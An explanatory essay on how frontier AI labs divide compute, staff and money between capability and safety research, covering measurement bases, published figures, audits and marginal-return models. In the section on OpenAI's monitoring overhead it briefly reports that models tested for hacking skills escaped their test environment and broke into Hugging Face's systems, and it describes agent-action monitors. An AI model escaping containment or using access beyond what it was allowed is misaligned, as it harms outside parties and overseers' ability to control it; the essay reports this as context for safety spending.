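# How Much of an AI Lab's Resources Should Go to Alignment

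## What a lab divides, and what its alignment share means

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each has a limited amount of computing capacity, research staff and money, which its managers divide among building stronger models, serving paying customers, and doing research meant to keep the models safe. People disagree about how large the safety share should be, and the percentages they quote are often percentages of different things.

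### Where the resources go

The scarcest resource is usually compute, or computing capacity. It is commonly measured in chip-hours, each equal to one AI processor running for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by comparing how many simple operations each can perform per second.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute into inference, capability research and safety research. Inference is running a trained model for customers to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips, and Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible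 pool".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs behind released models. Labs use the rest for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models they never release.

Labs also run their own models internally, including as coding agents for their engineers, in tests of new models, and to generate the practice attempts from which a model learns during training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes public reporting of how labs use compute, divides this internal inference by the work it supports, so an agent debugging code for the next training run counts toward capability research, and an agent checking a model for dishonest answers counts toward safety.

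Dean and Larsen also give an invented example of what a lab might disclose:

- 64 percent of compute on capability research
- 19 percent on serving customers, plus 2 percent on customer traffic that later feeds into training
- 4 percent on research with little effect on capability
- 4 percent on safeguard classifiers, which are models that check for misuse
- 7 percent idle, for example spare machines and new racks not yet in service

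A lab also divides its staff, and it can divide them quite differently from its compute. Researchers supply ideas and compute tests them, so a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. But the mix varies with the kind of work. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. A lab could therefore assign a large share of its researchers to safety but only a small share of its chips, and still give both its safety researchers and its other researchers what they need.

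Money is the third budget, and it pays for the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so for them compute is largely a recurring expense, like salaries. If compute and researchers were a lab's only costs, the safety share of its money would fall between the safety shares of the two, closer to the share for whichever costs more.

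### Alignment research and safety research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists two main activities for the company's alignment team. One is alignment training, which covers methods, environments and datasets for training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The other is evaluation and oversight, which covers tests of how models behave in many circumstances and the safety structures the lab builds around them.

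Safety research includes alignment research as well as work on misuse, testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank's computers may be doing exactly what its user intends, and preventing this is safety work even when the model's own goals are not in question. Most published figures cover safety research as a whole. The share that goes to alignment alone is the same or smaller, and usually nobody outside the lab knows by how much. "Safety share" here means the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety research.

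The line between safety research and capability research is harder to draw because much work serves both. Teaching a model to follow instructions better can make it safer and more useful. Effects outside the purpose of the research are called spillovers, and counting rules differ on how to treat them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's safety figure excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability as capability compute, whatever else it does.

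Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why someone might want such a strict rule. They are designing a legal or voluntary limit on capability research, and they expect companies to relabel their work to escape it. They therefore consider it a smaller error to count harmless work as capability research than to miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the most robust definition would count everything a lab does as capability research, but they reject it, partly because they think labs should be free to use their remaining compute for safety.

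A rule built to cap capability research will tend to understate how much safety work a lab does. That is acceptable for a cap, but it makes the rule a poor way to find out whether a lab neglects safety, since dual-purpose work can reduce risk too. Even in Dean and Larsen's simple example, the safety share depends on what counts as safety work. Research with little effect on capability takes 4 percent of compute, and adding the safeguard classifiers raises the share to 8 percent.

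### What a percentage needs

A safety share needs a numerator (what counts as safety work), a denominator (the total it is a share of) and a time period. For example, a hypothetical lab has one million identical chips, half for serving customers and half for research. Of the research chips, 470,000 are used for capability work and 30,000 for safety. The lab employs 1,000 researchers, 200 of them in safety.

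| Base | Total | Safety part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000,000 chips | 30,000 chips | 3% |
| Research compute | 500,000 chips | 30,000 chips | 6% |
| Research staff | 1,000 people | 200 people | 20% |

All three percentages are correct, so a critic could say the lab spends 3 percent on safety and its press office could reply that it spends 20. The compute and staff percentages differ because each capability researcher uses about 590 chips and each safety researcher about 150. Safety researchers might be short of compute, or their work might need less of it, but the percentages alone don't show which.

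To calculate the money share, suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, and a researcher costs $1 million a year. The lab then spends $17.5 billion on chips and $1 billion on researchers. Safety accounts for $525 million of the chip spending and $200 million of the researcher spending, or about 4 percent of the total. Leaving out the chips that serve customers raises the figure to about 7 percent. Both figures are close to the compute shares because the lab spends far more on chips than on researchers.

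Even "all compute" is hard to define, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to labs' models and run them in their own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for this capacity and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks that how it treats this capacity may change its estimates of the two companies' compute by 10 to 25 percent. A lab may also be unable to switch these chips to research. If a cloud partner ran another 200,000 chips for the invented lab's customers, counting those chips would lower the lab's safety share from 3 percent to 2.5 percent without any change in safety work.

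The period matters because research use is uneven. Suppose the safety team uses 90,000 chips for one week each month to run a large experiment, and 10,000 in each of the other three weeks. The average is still 30,000 chips, or 3 percent of all compute, but a one-week measurement would show either 9 percent or 1 percent. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks, each covering the full two weeks. But Anthropic's published figure of about 6 percent covers research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

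### Shares and amounts, stocks and flows

Labs' compute has been growing so fast that keeping alignment's share constant soon requires far more compute than keeping its amount constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan assumes the same pace, a doubling every six months.

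If the invented lab grows this fast and keeps its safety share at 3 percent, its safety researchers have 30,000 chips now, 120,000 in a year and 480,000 in two years. If it instead keeps them at 30,000 chips, the safety share falls to 0.75 percent after one year and about 0.2 percent after two. A lab growing at this rate could therefore truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety compute in a year when its safety share had halved.

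The amount shows what safety researchers can do, for instance whether they can repeat an experiment on a full-sized model, while the share shows what the lab gives up for safety and whether safety work is keeping up with capability work. If both shares stay constant, capability research at the invented lab also quadruples each year, and its lead over safety research grows from 440,000 chips to 1.76 million.

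It is unclear how much the growing amount of safety compute helps. In Gan's model, the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, so quadrupling the chips at the same share doesn't speed it up. This assumption is pessimistic, but it would be about right if each new generation of models made the safety problem harder in proportion to the compute used. If a fixed list of experiments would solve most of the problem, the amount would matter more and rapid growth in compute would help safety.

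Growth also opens a gap between a lab's stock of resources at a given moment, such as the chips it has on December 31, and its flow over a period, such as the chip-hours it uses during the year. Comparing a stock with a flow can mislead. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to an OpenAI memo, it had roughly three quarters of OpenAI's data center capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year, which would make its year-end stock look large relative to the year's flow. Cheaper chips could also explain some of the difference.

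The same distinction affects promises. Suppose the invented lab sets aside 20 percent of the chips it has on January 1, or 200,000 chips. This is similar to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of the compute it had secured to date. If the lab's chip count grows steadily fourfold over the year, those 200,000 chips make up about 9 percent of the compute it uses that year and 5 percent of the chips it has on the last day.

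### Marginal return and hazard

A marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of a resource. It is usually lower than the average return because the best projects tend to come first. Gan's baseline for capability research uses an elasticity of one half, which means that a 1 percent rise in research compute speeds up progress by about half a percent. The speed of progress is then proportional to the square root of compute. Halving the compute leaves about 71 percent of the speed, so the second half of the chips adds only about 29 percent. A lab deciding whether to move some chips to safety needs to know what those chips achieve now and what they would achieve after the move, rather than either team's average return.

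Hazard is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over a period, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H). Gan uses a scenario, based on risk judgments and not meant as a forecast, in which a lab at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. H is then about 1.39, an average hazard of roughly 0.077 a month. If safety research halved the hazard throughout, H would fall to 0.69 and the probability to 50 percent, a reduction of one third. When the starting risk is low, halving the hazard comes much closer to halving the probability, so a 10 percent risk would fall to about 5 percent.

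Proposals for setting the safety share draw on three principles. The first is equal marginal returns, where a lab moves resources between uses until one more unit would do as much good in safety research as anywhere else. The second is proportion to risk, where the lab raises the safety share as a catastrophe becomes more likely or more severe. The third is a fixed percentage, which the lab or a regulator sets in advance and keeps even when estimates of returns and risks change.

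## What labs spend now, and how it is measured

Before applying any of these principles, a lab or a regulator needs to know what share of the lab's resources now goes to safety. Anthropic has published a figure for its research compute. For the other large labs, outsiders have estimates of total compute, statements about particular systems, and counts of publications.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Computers can record chip-hours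 automatically, but records of how researchers divide their time depend largely on what the researchers report.

Anthropic calls its figure of about 6 percent conservative, according to IT之家, because it leaves out dual-purpose work and safety classifiers. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count of the company's safety work. If dual-purpose work took another 6 percent of research compute that week, counting it would double the share.

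Nobody outside the company can yet check the number. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary of the disclosure, says a check would require publishing the category definitions and rerunning the compute-sorting classifier on a random sample of the data. Reports also disagree about what the published 12 percent figure measures. IT之家 and Park report that safety took about 12 percent of the compute within AI-driven research, while EconoTimes gives 12 percent as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used.

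Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing gives a rough way to convert the 6 percent into a share of all compute. Gan reads the filing as showing that at least 73 percent of the company's compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research and development, and the same proportion held in the July week, safety research would have taken about 4.4 percent of Anthropic's compute (0.06 × 0.73). The true figure could be somewhat higher, since 73 percent is a minimum, or lower, since some of that compute may have served free users or sat idle.

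### Other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute was a promise about future spending, not a measurement of actual spending. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power these four developers and Anthropic use for research and for inference. Outsiders could use those estimates as the denominator when calculating each lab's safety share, but they would still need to know how much of the research was safety research.

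*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the distribution of compute as one of 14 metrics for tracking how AI changes AI research. According to the paper, companies could track it relatively easily, and third parties should start estimating it, along with the number of researchers, from public sources. The paper also suggests that governments collect the compute data confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals, because companies may consider it commercially sensitive.

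Industry totals would show whether the field as a whole was neglecting safety, but they could hide neglect at a single lab. If two labs with equal research compute used 10 percent and 2 percent of it for safety, the combined figure would be 6 percent, and a reader could not tell how much the labs differed. A government that wanted to act on the numbers would need each lab's figure, even if it kept those figures secret.

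### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had begun running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A month earlier, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. Because the figure applies only to the monitored work, it is not the share of OpenAI's resources that goes to safety.

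How much of OpenAI's total compute this takes depends on how much work the system covers. The invented lab from the previous section has one million chips and uses 470,000 of them for capability research. If it monitors work that uses 100,000 chips, a 20 percent overhead requires another 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of its total. If it monitors all its capability research and has to fit the monitoring into the same 470,000 chips, about 78,000 chips go to monitoring, or nearly 8 percent of the total, and about 392,000 remain for the research. Under Gan's square-root assumption, that would slow capability research by about 9 percent.

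Running a safeguard also differs from doing research in how long the benefit lasts. A monitor protects the lab while it is switched on, and it has to process new activity for as long as the agents keep working. Anthropic's system for checking agents' actions before they take effect handled more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Research produces knowledge that a lab can reuse. If researchers find a training method that makes models less deceptive, the lab may be able to apply it to later models without repeating the original experiments. In Gan's model, safety research matters because it builds knowledge that lowers the hazard later.

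Safety research and monitoring can both reduce risk, and a lab that doesn't understand its models well may get more protection this month from monitoring than from another experiment. But adding the two together can hide a lack of research. If a lab quadruples the work it monitors and the overhead rate stays constant, its monitoring compute also quadruples. Counting that compute as safety spending would let the lab report a large increase without starting any new safety projects. Developing a better monitor is still research, so a lab would need to count those experiments separately from the compute that later runs the monitor.

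The share of compute a lab devotes to safety doesn't include the time it loses when it pauses training for safety reasons. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this mainly delays the lab's models, because the lab can use the chips for other work in the meantime, as OpenAI did by running smaller training jobs and testing its safeguards.

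### Counting publications

Publications are easier to observe than compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a post on a personal website, uses them to compare three labs. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's blog (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. Google's Gemini Flash 3 estimated from the titles alone how likely each publication was to be about safety, capability or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each lab to estimate how the share of safety publications changed over time.

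The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised the author, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

The method has several problems. Rounding loses information. If ten titles each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety, about four of them probably are, but the count is zero. The three collections also differ in kind, since a company has different reasons for putting a post on its website's front page than for adding a paper to an index. The author suspects that OpenAI has a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site that the author did not include. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models,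 which lowers its safety share.

The most serious problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that labs choose what to publish. They have commercial reasons to keep methods for building stronger models secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results. Suppose the invented lab's 200 safety researchers and 800 other researchers each produce one result a year, and the lab publishes three quarters of the safety results and a tenth of the others. It then publishes 150 safety papers and 80 others, so safety makes up 65 percent of its publications but only 20 percent of its researchers and 6 percent of its research compute.

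If the lab later decided to promote its products and published 240 of the other results, the safety share of its publications would fall to 38 percent with no change in staff or chips. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where the author suggests that the part of the company behind products such as its coding agent may simply have become more vocal. The study is a reasonable measure of what the labs chose to put on these pages, but it provides little evidence of how they divided their resources. The author says its biggest fault is that it weights every item equally, so a short post counts as much as a year's work by a large team.

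### How an outsider could audit the share

Dean and Larsen describe how a lab could produce a compute figure that outsiders could check. The lab would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and datasets, and any other jobs or agents it started. For customer traffic, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the lab later used the text for training. If the lab has agreed not to keep a customer's data, the log would contain no transcript, so an auditor could see how much compute the customer used but not what it was for.

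The company would then convert the different chips to a common unit, estimate idle time, and sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. AI classifiers would do part of the sorting and people the rest. The regular public report would include the totals, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

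Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants government support for these audits if possible. He argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research needs these audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The auditor therefore has to check that the log is both complete and accurate.

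Dean and Larsen designed the scheme mainly to verify a slowdown. In their example of a lab that is not slowing down, capability work takes 66 percent of compute, including the customer traffic that feeds into training. In a paced version of the same lab, capability work takes 20 percent, customers get about half, and research with little effect on capability rises from 4 to 11 percent. They think the basic scheme would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that more auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

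An error of that size would not hide a cut from 66 to 20 percent. But if it means 6 percent of total compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that the unpaced lab spends on research with little effect on capability. An audit could then confirm that the lab had slowed down, but not whether its safety research had grown or shrunk. To measure a small safety share well, auditors would have to examine safety projects much more closely than other projects.

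The public might also see little of the evidence behind an audit. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR had extensive access to the company to study how much AI speeds up its research, not how it divides its compute. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Logs of training jobs would be at least as sensitive, so an audit of the safety share would probably work similarly, with readers having to trust the auditor.

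### Classifying work that serves both purposes

Even with a complete log, someone would have to decide what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability activities. Limiting those activities should substantially slow AI progress, it should still do so when companies reframe their work to avoid the limit, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Their definition excludes some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they would consider dropping these exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They regard activities that use very little compute as negligible, however a reviewer classifies them.

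Suppose the invented lab uses 20,000 of its research chips to train a model to check its own reasoning for mistakes and dishonest steps. The model becomes more honest and better at mathematics. Anthropic's rule would exclude the project from safety work, and Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work. Westover and Sheffield's definition would probably exclude it too, since a project that improves general reasoning is hard to call narrow. They would care little how a pilot version on 50 chips was classified.

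Research is harder to classify when it benefits capability only slightly. Dean and Larsen count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability compute, but they define the remaining research as having minimal effects on capability, rather than none. If the honesty project raised mathematics scores by a tenth of a percent, two careful reviewers could classify it differently. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many such edge cases, but they think the exact line is unimportant as long as a company cannot use non-capability compute to greatly improve its models.

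The safety share, though, depends a good deal on where the line is drawn. For the invented lab, it is 6 percent of research compute if the honesty project is left out, 8 percent if half of the project is counted as safety, and 10 percent if all of it is. No measurement shows that half is the right fraction, though splitting the project looks fair. Knowing whether the lab would have run the project without any benefit to capability would be more informative. Logs can't show that, so the most practical solution may be to publish both the strict and the broad figure and describe the largest projects that make up the difference.

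### When the share becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Suppose a regulator requires the invented lab to spend at least 10 percent of its research compute on safety. The lab could move 20,000 chips from capability research to new safety experiments, which would slow its next model. Or it could reclassify the honesty project as safety research, which would meet the requirement without changing any of the lab's research.

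A lab could also raise its reported safety share by making its safety experiments larger than they need to be, or by doing some of its capability research elsewhere. If it moved capability work that uses 100,000 chips to an outside company and left it out of the report, its safety share would rise from 6 to 7.5 percent, because its 30,000 safety chips would be counted against a total of 400,000 instead of 500,000. Dean and Larsen count external compute and misclassified capability work among the evasions that worry them most, and they note that both can happen without deliberate deception. A manager classifying a borderline project may sincerely prefer the category that helps the company meet its target. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their reports that they are doing neither, preferably in a document that carries legal liability if the statement is false.

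A strict definition makes relabelling harder, but it can discourage useful safety work. If the regulator capped capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety, the honesty project would count toward the cap and compete for chips with work that only makes models stronger. The lab might replace it with a project that more clearly counts as safety but reduces risk less. Someone who cared more about increasing alignment research than about slowing progress might therefore choose a looser rule and spend more on auditing.

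Random samples would catch large-scale relabelling more easily than small amounts. If a tenth of the compute that a lab reports as non-capability research is capability work, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute has about a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If the fraction is one in a hundred, the chance is about 26 percent per report, although the cumulative chance would rise over repeated reports. In both cases a reader would have only the company's own description from which to recognize a mislabelled project, so the auditor would need access to the code and data behind the sample.

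## Setting the share by marginal returns

An audit can show how a lab divides its compute, but not whether the division is good. Under the rule of equal marginal returns, the lab should move chips between capability and safety research until the last 1,000 chips would do equal good in either place. Where the best alternative to safety research is serving customers, the same rule applies to the chips used for that.

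As chips move, diminishing returns narrow the gap in marginal returns until there is no reason to move more. The rule doesn't define what counts as good. A lab's shareholders and the public could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much should go to alignment, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no stock in the lab, and the lab may value staying ahead of its rivals.

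### The simplest case

Let *s* be the safety share and *x* the share for everything else, so that x + s = 1. Suppose the value of the lab's work is x^a × s^b. The exponents are elasticities, so 1 percent more safety compute raises value by about *b* percent.

One more unit of safety compute then adds b/s times the total value, and one more unit of other compute adds a/x times the total value. At the best split these are equal:

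b/s = a/x, so b(1 − s) = as, and s = b/(a + b)

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, half the compute should go to safety. A 5 percent share is right only if *a* is 19 times *b*. The best share does not depend on the lab's size, so it stays the same when the lab's compute quadruples.

The formula is convenient, but it has no place for the probability of a catastrophe.

### Adding a catastrophe

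An illustrative formula with catastrophe in it is:

value = (1 − s)^a × exp(−H0 × (s/s0)^(−β))

The first factor is the value of everything the lab does with its other compute if no catastrophe happens. The second is the probability of avoiding one. H0 is the cumulative hazard at a starting share s0, here 5 percent, and β measures how well safety research works. Increasing safety compute by 1 percent lowers the hazard by about β percent. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the safety share halves the hazard. The formula treats a catastrophe as the loss of all value and omits how much people would pay to lower the risk.

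Taking the logarithm of the value and setting its derivative to zero gives the first-order condition:

a × s/(1 − s) = β × H, where H = H0 × (s/s0)^(−β)

The left side is the percentage of value the lab loses on other work when it raises safety compute by 1 percent. The right side is the percentage it gains from a better chance of survival. The cost rises with *s* and the benefit falls, so they cross once, at the best share. With *a* = 0.5:

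| Risk at a 5% share | β | Best share | Cost and benefit of 1% more safety compute | Risk at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.009% of value | 1.7% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.085% of value | 15.6% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 34.5% | 0.264% of value | 41.0% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.060% of value | 21.2% |

In the 25 percent case with β = 0.5, the benefit and loss from moving chips to safety are equal at a 14.5 percent share. H0 is −ln(0.75), or 0.288, and dividing it by the square root of 2.9 gives a hazard of 0.169 at that share. The benefit is half the hazard, 0.085, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.145/0.855, also 0.085. At the original 5 percent share, the benefit is 0.144 and the loss is only 0.026, so the lab gains by moving chips to safety.

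These numbers illustrate the rule and are not estimates. The 5 percent share and the 25 and 75 percent risks come from Gan's scenario, and the values of β are guesses.

In the example, a lab facing a 1 percent risk should cut its safety share and accept a somewhat higher risk. At 25 percent risk, any share between 10 and 20 percent gives a value within 1 percent of the best. At 75 percent risk, staying at a 5 percent share gives up about half of the attainable value.

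More effective safety research also doesn't always justify a larger share. At 25 percent risk, raising β from 0.5 to 1 increases the best share only from 14.5 to 15.6 percent, and raising it to 2 lowers the share to 13.5 percent because the lab soon has little risk left to remove.

The formula is least plausible near zero, where it implies that a lab that does no safety research is certain to cause a catastrophe. Gan instead assumes that half of the safety learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns from, for example, studying its deployed models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models spending by an AI provider and the firms that build on its model, also uses an exponent β for how fast safety training data lowers accident costs. It adds one to the provider's amount of data to represent the safety a model has before any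 extra training, and includes costs that remain even for a perfectly trained model. Such details can change the best share. If safety research could affect only half of the hazard in the 25 percent case, the best share would fall from 14.5 to about 9.5 percent.

### Logarithmic returns and neglectedness

A lab that has no measurements of β might use a general pattern in research returns. In essays for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that these returns are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds a similar benefit.

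The argument starts with a single problem that is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, with no benefit before then. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt considers cases where no tenfold range has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing it. We can approximate this simply by treating every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold. If the range runs from L to U, the chance of success by effort z is ln(z/L)/ln(U/L), and the chance added by one more unit of effort is proportional to 1/z.

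Suppose solving a problem takes between 100 and 1,000,000 units of effort. Before work starts, each doubling of effort within that range has a 7.5 percent chance of bringing the solution. A team that has spent 1,000 units without success has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding with the next 1,000. After 100,000 units without success, that chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field of many problems under three assumptions: their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single problem dwarfs the rest. There are then about as many problems of difficulty around 1,000 as around 100, but they take ten times as much effort to solve, so returns are roughly logarithmic. This changes little if researchers choose problems badly. One of the essay's examples has 100 problems,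 each 5 percent harder than the one before. Logarithmic returns would make an extra unit of effort a fifth as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200. If researchers work on all the problems at once, it is about a quarter as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of the same series, compares the prediction with data, including drug approvals. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest recovery. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviews evidence from computer chips, agriculture, health and other fields, and finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not yield constant progress. These findings support diminishing returns in general, but they are weaker evidence about the logarithmic form or about alignment, a young field that may have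 one dominant problem. If most of the benefit depends on learning to tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its testers, the third assumption fails and returns are logarithmic only in expectation.

Logarithmic returns underlie a popular argument about neglected problems, which comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where resources do the most good. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the movement's forum, gives the usual formula:

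marginal impact = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving another 1 percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1 percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from adding one more unit, so it is proportional to 1/R, where R is the resources already in use. By definition, the product of the three is the good done by one more unit of resources. It can be used to predict how returns change as R grows only if importance and tractability stay constant, which is the same as assuming logarithmic returns.

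The invented lab has 470,000 capability chips and 30,000 safety chips, so one more chip is a 15.7 times larger percentage increase for safety research than for capability research. By this argument, the current split is right only if doubling capability research is worth 15.7 times as much as doubling safety research. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent of research compute implies the same ratio, although a broader count of safety work would lower the ratio.

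The calculation leaves out research done outside the lab. Labs have fewer reasons to hide safety results than capability results, so the hypothetical lab can probably use much of the world's safety research but little of its rivals' capability research. If outside safety research were equivalent to another 120,000 chips for the lab, its safety total would rise to 150,000 and the ratio would drop to 3.1.

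Uncertainty about timing has the opposite effect. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) points out that if the world needs a solution early, it will have done less work by then, so each extra unit of work is worth more. A lab unsure when dangerous models will arrive should therefore give early scenarios more weight than their probability and stakes alone would justify.

### Where the argument breaks down

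*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that the smaller field doesn't necessarily have the higher marginal return, even if both fields have diminishing returns. Suppose the next 1,000 chips would produce one unit of benefit in safety and three in capabilities. The chips would do more good in capabilities, even though that field is more crowded and returns may be diminishing in both. Oesterheld (2020) similarly argues that the resources already invested are easy to count, but estimating marginal value from that count requires knowing the shape of the returns curve, which is hard.

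Some work also has a minimum useful scale. If an experiment needs 50,000 chips for a month because the behavior under study appears only in the largest models, a team with 30,000 chips learns nothing from starting it. Another 1,000 chips would look worthless, but another 20,000 would be extremely valuable because the team could then run the experiment. A lab that moved chips to the team in small steps and checked the results after each one would stop too soon.

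Returns can increase for other reasons. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes the set-up costs of a field where almost nobody works and newcomers have no earlier research to build on. A new alignment team might spend its first year writing software and learning which experiments fail, then be much more productive in its second. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticizes effective altruist research for relying on diminishing returns and easy early gains, and connects these assumptions to the charge that the movement neglects changes to large institutions.

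With increasing returns, equalizing marginal returns can lead to the worst choice. *Concave and convex altruism* traces the neglectedness heuristic to concave returns, where each added unit of resources yields less than the last. With convex returns, each added unit yields more. Suppose the value is x² + s², where x and s are the shares of resources given to two uses and add up to 1. Marginal returns are equal when each use gets half, but the total value is then 0.5, compared with 1 if either use gets everything. A lab that suspects increasing returns has to compare whole plans, such as a 5 percent share and a 25 percent share, because small changes to its current share won't reveal which is better.

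For a problem that is either solved or not, logarithmic returns come from uncertainty over a wide range of possible difficulties, so they are a poor assumption when the lab knows a good deal about how hard the problem is. A few more chips would do almost nothing if researchers were confident that a reliable solution needed between ten and twenty times the effort available before a dangerous model arrives, or if the solution were already secure. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part that requires 1,000 units, so success is impossible before that point and may be quite likely soon after it. The extra chips matter most when success is in doubt and the available effort is close to what the problem needs.

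### Spillovers in both directions

The rule needs a correction when research for one purpose also serves the other. Let m_s be the direct benefit of the last safety chip and m_c the direct benefit of the last capability chip, after subtracting any risk it adds. Suppose each safety chip also does a fraction *k* of a capability chip's work, and each capability chip does a fraction *j* of a safety chip's work. The lab should then equate the full benefits:

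m_s + k × m_c = m_c + j × m_s, or m_s × (1 − j) = m_c × (1 − k)

If *k* is 0.2 and *j* is zero, safety research should get more chips until the direct benefit of its last chip falls to 80 percent of the last capability chip's. In the catastrophe example with 25 percent risk, this raises the best safety share from 14.5 to 16.9 percent. If *j* is 0.1 and *k* is zero, the last safety chip's direct benefit has to be 11 percent higher than the last capability chip's, so the best safety share falls.

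This assumes that the last capability chip does more good than harm. If it does net harm, spillovers from safety research into capability are harmful too. When the last capability chip does four times as much harm as a safety chip does direct good, a safety project does net harm once *k* exceeds 0.25. A lab following the rule would cut the harmful capability research, but an outside funder of safety work can't force the lab to.

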